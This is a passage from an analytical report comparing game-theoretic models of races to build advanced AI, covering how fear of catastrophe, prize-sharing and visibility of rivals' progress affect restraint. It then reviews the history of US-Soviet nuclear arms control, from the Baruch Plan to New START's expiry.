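The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a capability gap. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so that the frontrunner would win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent. Equal rivals with a C of 1.2 could agree to pause, but here a promise to pause from the frontrunner would not change the laggard's choice, because the laggard already expects the frontrunner to pause. An agreement would have to offer the laggard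 something better than a 44 per cent chance of winning.

For equal rivals, changing W or σ moves the boundaries a long way:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pausing is the best reply to a pause from | Pausing is the best reply to a race from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | C = 0.23 | C = 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |

If W is cut to 0.7, the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win. Coming second is then less bad, so both boundaries fall. If W fell below about 0.57, pausing would be the best reply to a pause at any C, even zero. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore do as much to encourage a pause as a new warning about its dangers.

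Halving σ makes luck matter less and speed matter more, so a state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time instead of 68. Pausing alone becomes very risky. Both boundaries of the trust game rise, the upper one much further than the lower, and the game now covers the range from 1.59 to 8.86. In that range, even governments that are very afraid of losing control might still race if they did not trust each other.

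### Testing the assumptions

In this model somebody always builds superintelligence, even if both states pause. A joint pause is worth 0.5 because each state still has an even chance of a safe win, so it is closer to a slow, perfectly careful race than to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants. A real halt would remove the chance of winning as well as the danger. By the LessWrong formula, which compares racing with a real halt, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe produces a trust game only if catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The assumption that careful development is perfectly safe matters less. If careful development carried a 5 per cent risk, the trust game's boundaries at W = 1 and σ = 0.2 would be 0.87 and 1.76, a narrower range in much the same place.

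In the model by Roussel and colleagues, σ can only measure noise in who wins, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and conclude that such doubt favours restraint, but the equations do not support this. If superintelligence might be impossible, and racing had no downside in that case, the doubt would shrink the gains from racing and from pausing in the same proportion and leave the boundaries where they were. The model does show that restraint is easier when states doubt that a sprint would decide the race.

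Racing adds 0.15 to capability and the same amount to the risk of losing control. Leaders may not believe that the two rise equally. If they thought they could race just as fast at a risk of only 5 per cent, the boundaries would rise to 4.28 and 9.61. Overconfidence about safety could therefore block an agreement even between governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

The model assumes that both states put the same value on C. If they disagree, one sceptical government is enough to prevent a joint pause. Suppose one government puts C at 0.5 and its equal rival puts it at 1.5. The first will race whatever the second does, so the second does better to race too. If the second put C at 2.5 instead, it would pause and the first would race alone.

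In Roussel and colleagues' model, two single-minded states each move once. Real governments can change course, and they answer to voters, armed forces and companies. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause only until a little more safety was worth less than getting ahead of its rival, and that extra competitors would make a pause harder, in line with earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The model also ends when one state succeeds, though a loser might go on to build an unsafe system of its own.

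Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move real governments towards a trust game. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This is weak evidence about how much harm leaders expect. Polls don't show what leaders would give up to avoid the outcomes the public fears, and Trump has since repealed Biden's order.

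### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two equal countries. Each develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

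A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost c, and in a trust game if it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, so a shared cost of 0.5 puts them in a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 2 puts them in a trust game.

There is no equivalent of Safe Harmony, however large c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both will suffer the full harm even if the other holds back, so the other may as well accelerate too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a state that pauses while its rival races still lowers the overall risk of catastrophe. With equal rivals and σ at 0.2, it wins 32 per cent of the time and keeps control when it does, which cuts the risk from 15 to about 10 per cent.

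Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, until one produces AGI. In this version, countries also care about what AI earns them before then. Suppose that accelerating alone still brings a net gain of 0.7 when AGI arrives (1.2 minus a cost of 0.5), and that each country keeps the same pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 0.08 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn at least 0.7 more per round.

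Restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. While AGI is distant, this threat is enough if both countries earn more per round by developing carefully than by racing. They might not, since faster progress usually means better products sooner. The threat also works only if cheating is visible, and it weakens as AGI approaches because fewer rounds remain in which to punish it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

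### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. In Tan's model, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. Deployment costs I, and the state that comes second gets a share S of the value. Tan assumes S is close to zero.

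With S at zero, the two payoffs are:

Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Come second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

For example, let π be 0.85, I be 10, V be 20 and D be 100. Deploying first is worth −8 and coming second is worth −15, so a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −143 and −150, and the advantage of going first is still 7. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from about 12 to 29 when D is 100, and from about 12 to 188 when D is 1,000.

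Fear of catastrophe can speed up deployment if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 100, and a government believes its own system has a 0.85 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.75. Deploying first then appears to reduce the expected loss by 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the government would deploy a system of almost any value.

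Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. That outcome is worth zero, which is better than −8, so a state would deploy only if it expected its rival to. This is a trust game, and Tan assumes that trust has already failed. Tan largely acknowledges this, writing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while in the newer model the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

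Tan's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, and the value at which a first strike becomes worthwhile rises with D. When S is zero, the formula for that value is the same as the one for when deploying AGI is better than nobody deploying it. Reliable assurance would make the AI race work like the standoff, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

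### Which assumptions make the models disagree

| | Roussel and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might the rival hold back? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does holding back against a racing rival reduce the danger? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of a worse catastrophe on equal rivals | Prisoner's dilemma, then trust game, then both pause | Prisoner's dilemma, then trust game | None on the decision to deploy |

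The first assumption matters most because it determines whether fear of catastrophe can lead to an agreement. The second, which depends partly on engineering, determines whether a state would ever pause alone. Caution would protect everyone if a careful state that came first could stop others from building unsafe systems, but one side's caution achieves little if the danger arises whenever any state accelerates.

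The models make different predictions about a serious but survivable AI accident. In the RAND model, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of c could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Tan expects such a warning to have little effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, either by penalising deployment without a safety certificate or by sharing the prize. The liability Tan calculates is twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which no company or government could put up in advance. Prize-sharing looks more practical. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the second state 37.5 per cent of the value would remove the suicide region. In all three models, a smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier.

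Which model fits better may also depend on timing. While AGI is some way off, governments can watch each other and change course, as in the repeated RAND game. Once each believes that the other is about to deploy, Tan's assumptions become more realistic. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would keep rivals calm early on but could set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing side sees that it is about to lose. An agreement that offered only assurance, without promising the loser a share of the prize, would be weakest at that point.

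## How racing lowers safety, and what knowing the rival's progress changes

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a fixed 15 per cent risk of losing control. Real developers can choose how much care to give up for speed, and their choice depends partly on how close they think their rivals are. In most models of that choice, competition lowers safety. Whether rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress depends on the model.

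### How much safety a developer gives up

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s.

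Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Enmity therefore plays the same role as the winner's advantage W in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets just under s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

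s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The leader wins the race, but it has to be this careless to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. Halving enmity to 0.4 doubles safety to 0.5. If the two teams are level, safety falls to zero.

The formulas in the paper also give the average risk of disaster when capabilities vary at random. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the results are:

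| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then gain less, on average, from cutting safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks to compensate. When everyone's capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, and the top two teams are more likely to be close when more teams compete.

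Both findings have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information if enmity and μ are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when all capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

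Sharing the prize makes firms more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms regard those donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.5 without the promise, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. But the promise has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with that much money might have the power to break it.

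### Keeping capability in step with safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as capability moves further above the threshold. "Pacing" means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

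A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and g, the speed of pacing relative to racing, is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10 per cent a year. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, by 5 per cent a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but brings a yearly risk of losing everything. If that risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, joint pacing pays both firms more once the risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent a year.

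When each firm can see the other's capability, 5 per cent is also the risk at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. A firm that broke away would set off a race between both, leaving it worse off than if it had kept pacing. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − g)α, or 15 per cent. Above that level, a firm slightly ahead of a racing rival would do better to slow down, because its own capability determines the danger until the rival catches up.

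| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

In the middle range the firms are in a trust game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down on its own. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 2 and 6 per cent.

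Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay secret for a fixed time before release. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival's later response does not erase. Pacing fails below the lower boundary and holds above the upper one, whatever the delay. Between the two, it holds only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, a risk of 6 per cent supports pacing only if hidden work is revealed within about 17 months. If the risk is 10 per cent, the limit is nearly eight years. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the risk is only just large enough to justify restraint.

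The players in this model are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players counted the harm to everyone else. A government would presumably count some of that harm, but it might also value a lead for reasons other than profit, such as the fear of coercion.

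### Why openness helps in one model and hurts in another

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hiding it increases the danger. The findings differ mainly because the two models let developers do different things with the knowledge. In the first, each team makes a single choice, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by being less careful. In the second, a firm can watch whether its rival is keeping to the slower speed and race if it is not, and this threat deters the rival from speeding up.

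*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to two states and lets the weaker one sometimes win by chance. "Decisiveness" is how strongly a small lead determines the winner. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the paper's main example, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is below about 6, so public information is safer than private below that level and more dangerous above it. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1, on a scale where full safety sets a state back by 1, gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

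Two Cold War cases illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information about Soviet weakness might have prevented much of the build-up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and it made President Eisenhower speed up an American satellite programme that had been a low priority.

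These cases show that information can change how fast a state races. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model and give few details of precautions that either side dropped.

Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they prioritised speed. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would be fairly safe early on and most dangerous near the end, unless the rivals had already agreed on limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information has different effects where agreements are possible, because each state can then make its behaviour depend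 on the other's.

Openness can still backfire when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two firms that can permanently stop development. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because whichever stops first falls behind while the danger continues. A shorter delay usually helps. But if a firm fears that its rival would never stop, a short delay gives it a reason to wait for proof before stopping itself.

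In one example, the technology is very dangerous and a firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news about the rival takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof is too tempting and they race to disaster. Below 0.6 units, the rival would respond so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

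| Model | What rivals can see | Can they respond? | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | No | Usually more dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability | No | Safer if luck matters a lot, more dangerous if small leads decide the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Progress of unreleased models | Yes, by changing speed | Pacing becomes easier |
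| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Whether the rival has stopped | Yes, by stopping for good | Usually safer, but can be worse when trust is middling |

Knowing each other's progress could therefore affect the United States and China in opposite ways, depending on whether they have an agreement. Without one, proof that Chinese laboratories were only three months behind might lead American ones to shorten their safety tests. If the two countries had agreed to limit the pace of development, regular proof of where each side stood could keep both to the agreement, provided that inspectors could obtain that proof. On this reasoning, governments should agree on limits before they open their laboratories to each other, or at the same time.

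### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* when regulation would improve on what developers do without it. In their model, developers repeatedly compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careful developers move at speed 1, while careless ones move at a higher speed, s, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

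When the prize is large and close, two thresholds matter. Developers as a group do better if all are careful once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. But carefulness spreads by imitation only once the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

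- **Below 33 per cent**, carelessness spreads and the group benefits from it. Rules that enforce caution only slow useful work.
- **Between 33 and 78 per cent**, carelessness spreads although everyone would be better off careful. Regulation helps here.
- **Above 78 per cent**, developers become careful of their own accord, so rules add little.

With more than two competitors in each race, the middle range grows and the top range disappears. When the prize is far away, developers depend on their current products and may instead be more careful than is good for the group. In that case, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

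The model usefully shows that a rule can be unnecessary or harmful, but its thresholds would be a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI. It measures welfare by the developers' average earnings, so the worst a disaster can do is reduce those earnings to nothing. This is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model in exchange for faster development. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster.

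### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Developers could move dangerously fast even if nobody cared about winning, because each bears only part of the risk it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this cause from the desire to win. Three hypothetical companies decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field takes them 18 months if they race, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

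In this model, a racing company delays another month only if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 8.3 per cent. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough, and that threshold reflects ordinary impatience for profits. The racing company's threshold is higher by 0.5 points because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, and by another 7.5 points because arriving early could win it a commercial prize.

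| What drives the companies, besides impatience | Share of compute spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the uncounted danger | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| The uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the possible reduction in risk depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Ending the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the possible reduction. Ending it after the other cause has been removed cuts the risk from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the possible reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent.

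These figures come from an invented scenario, not measurements of the industry. Gan took the 75 per cent risk and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. The strength of the contest is then whatever value leads them to choose that half, so the model was bound to give the contest a large role. The finding that the two causes multiply each other is more reliable. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will pursue a prize it would otherwise consider too risky.

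Two other results bear on regulation. If only one of the three companies slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Companies also offset part of any gain in safety by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 per cent, but it would fall to 63 if nobody sped up.

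Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each published every discovery immediately, since none could then get ahead. Publishing discoveries would give rivals the technology itself, which goes much further than revealing how advanced a company's AI is. This would be hard to achieve between governments that want to keep military secrets, and Gan's model does not include foreign rivals.

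### Evidence that competitors have cut safety

All these models assume that a developer can go faster by being less careful. None uses records of what AI developers have done. Han and colleagues built theirs partly because data on the AI race are hard to get.

The best-known historical case is the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and others were still worried when the Trinity test went ahead in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project from the start. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

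The case only partly supports the models. The project checked the danger before the test, so it did not simply skip a precaution to save time. It also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing Daniel Ellsberg. A project that began because of a rival can keep working the same way after the rival is gone.

For AI, the papers' evidence comes from statements by company leaders. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange. The exchange is good evidence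 that two leading developers see themselves in a trust game and are moving faster than they would like. It does not show that either has dropped a safety measure because of a rival, and executives have an obvious reason to blame their speed on competitors. Internal records showing that a company shortened its tests after a rival's release would be much stronger evidence.

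## What nuclear arms control did and did not prevent

The nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is the longest test of whether agreements between hostile great powers can stop an arms race. The two countries began negotiating in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and signed their first agreements in 1963. None of their agreements averted the race, and the world's stock of warheads grew until 1986. Some agreements limited parts of the race, and others made it less dangerous.

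### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about half a dozen atomic bombs, according to the French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt, and the Soviet Union had none. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the raw material. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that this would make inspection easier. Any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would not need to work out what it was for.

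The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), destroy existing ones within three months. Compliance checks would come later. Each proposal put the risk on the other country. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

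The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about enforcement. Baruch insisted on punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months in which neither side showed any willingness to move. Papers from Stalin's archive, introduced in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest a little more Soviet flexibility. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system. In December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

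A compromise over the order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The plan also offered little to the country that was behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Similarly, in one case of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard in an unequal race keeps racing even if the leader is willing to pause.

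### The missile gap

Without inspections, each country had to guess what the other was building. In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. The US Army and Navy expected 50, and the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, expected 200. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record all three forecasts. The Soviet Union had four, so even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times the true number.

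Satellite photographs ended the myth of a missile gap. In September 1961, *National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61*, which the State Department has since published, reported the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile bases. It said the number was probably low because the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller model.

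Accurate information did not stop the build-up. The United States now knew it was ahead, but it went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union deployed its new model too, and by mid-1964 American analysts put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers, according to State Department records. Satellite photographs could correct an exaggerated fear, but by then each country had the other's real missile programme to react to. The satellites mattered more a decade later, when they let each side count the other's launchers and so agree on a limit.

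### From the Cuban crisis to the INF Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the first agreements. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree to ban underground tests as well, because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both countries continued testing underground.

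The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty deserves part of the credit, but American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons.

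In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson sent a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about missile defences. He said that Soviet defences would create pressure in the United States to build more missiles to get through them, that Moscow would then feel compelled to respond, and that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. George Perkovich, in *No Losers*, credits the letter with starting the talks that led to two agreements in 1972.

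The first was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country to defend only two small areas, later reduced to one. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the reason for leaving cities undefended was that a country that could block most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival might attack even earlier to avoid losing its missiles. The second agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added more warheads.

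The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated weapons instead of capping them. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each admitted the other's inspectors to its bases. The inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked the same from outside. They did this with equipment that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

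| Agreement | What it restricted | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| NPT, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | The size of existing arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Missiles |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
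| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads and their launchers | Warheads in storage and short-range weapons |

The arsenals could keep growing for more than a decade after SALT I because each limit pushed some of the competition into whatever the agreement had left out (see the last column). The ABM Treaty came closest to averting a race, since neither country built a nationwide missile defence while it was in force. But they might not have built one even without the treaty, because the defences of the time may not have worked well enough to be worth building.

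### When limits became possible

The superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles only once both could retaliate after any attack. An extra hundred missiles then gave neither much advantage, so neither lost much by agreeing to stop. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The two countries were too unequal to agree in 1946, when there were few weapons to give up, and by the time they were equal enough, in 1972, they already had thousands of warheads.

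China's position today fits the same pattern. It has about 620 warheads, against 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one. It has long said that the two larger powers must cut their stockpiles before it will negotiate.

Crises have both helped and hindered arms control, and they may help only if they leave both sides afraid of the same thing. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into agreement within a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington broke off talks with Moscow on strategic stability, and Russia later halted inspections.

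Each side was also willing to limit only what it could check. The test ban left out underground explosions because the two countries could not agree on inspections, and SALT I counted launchers rather than the warheads inside them because satellites could see only the launchers. Inspections that confirm a rival is complying may also reveal where its forces are weak. This trade-off is central to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of why arms control is rare. Measures that only make a race safer, such as the hotline or a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, avoid much of this problem because they do not limit the weapons themselves.

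### Fewer warheads, then no limits

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. Officials often attribute the reduction to arms control, and some of it did follow from the START I treaty of 1991. But in the same year George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also promised, without any treaty, to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons.

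The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Military stockpiles are growing again. In *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI expects that countries will soon add warheads faster than they dismantle old ones. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, and the Pentagon projects that it will reach 1,000 warheads by 2030.

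New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said afterwards that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a broader treaty covering Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

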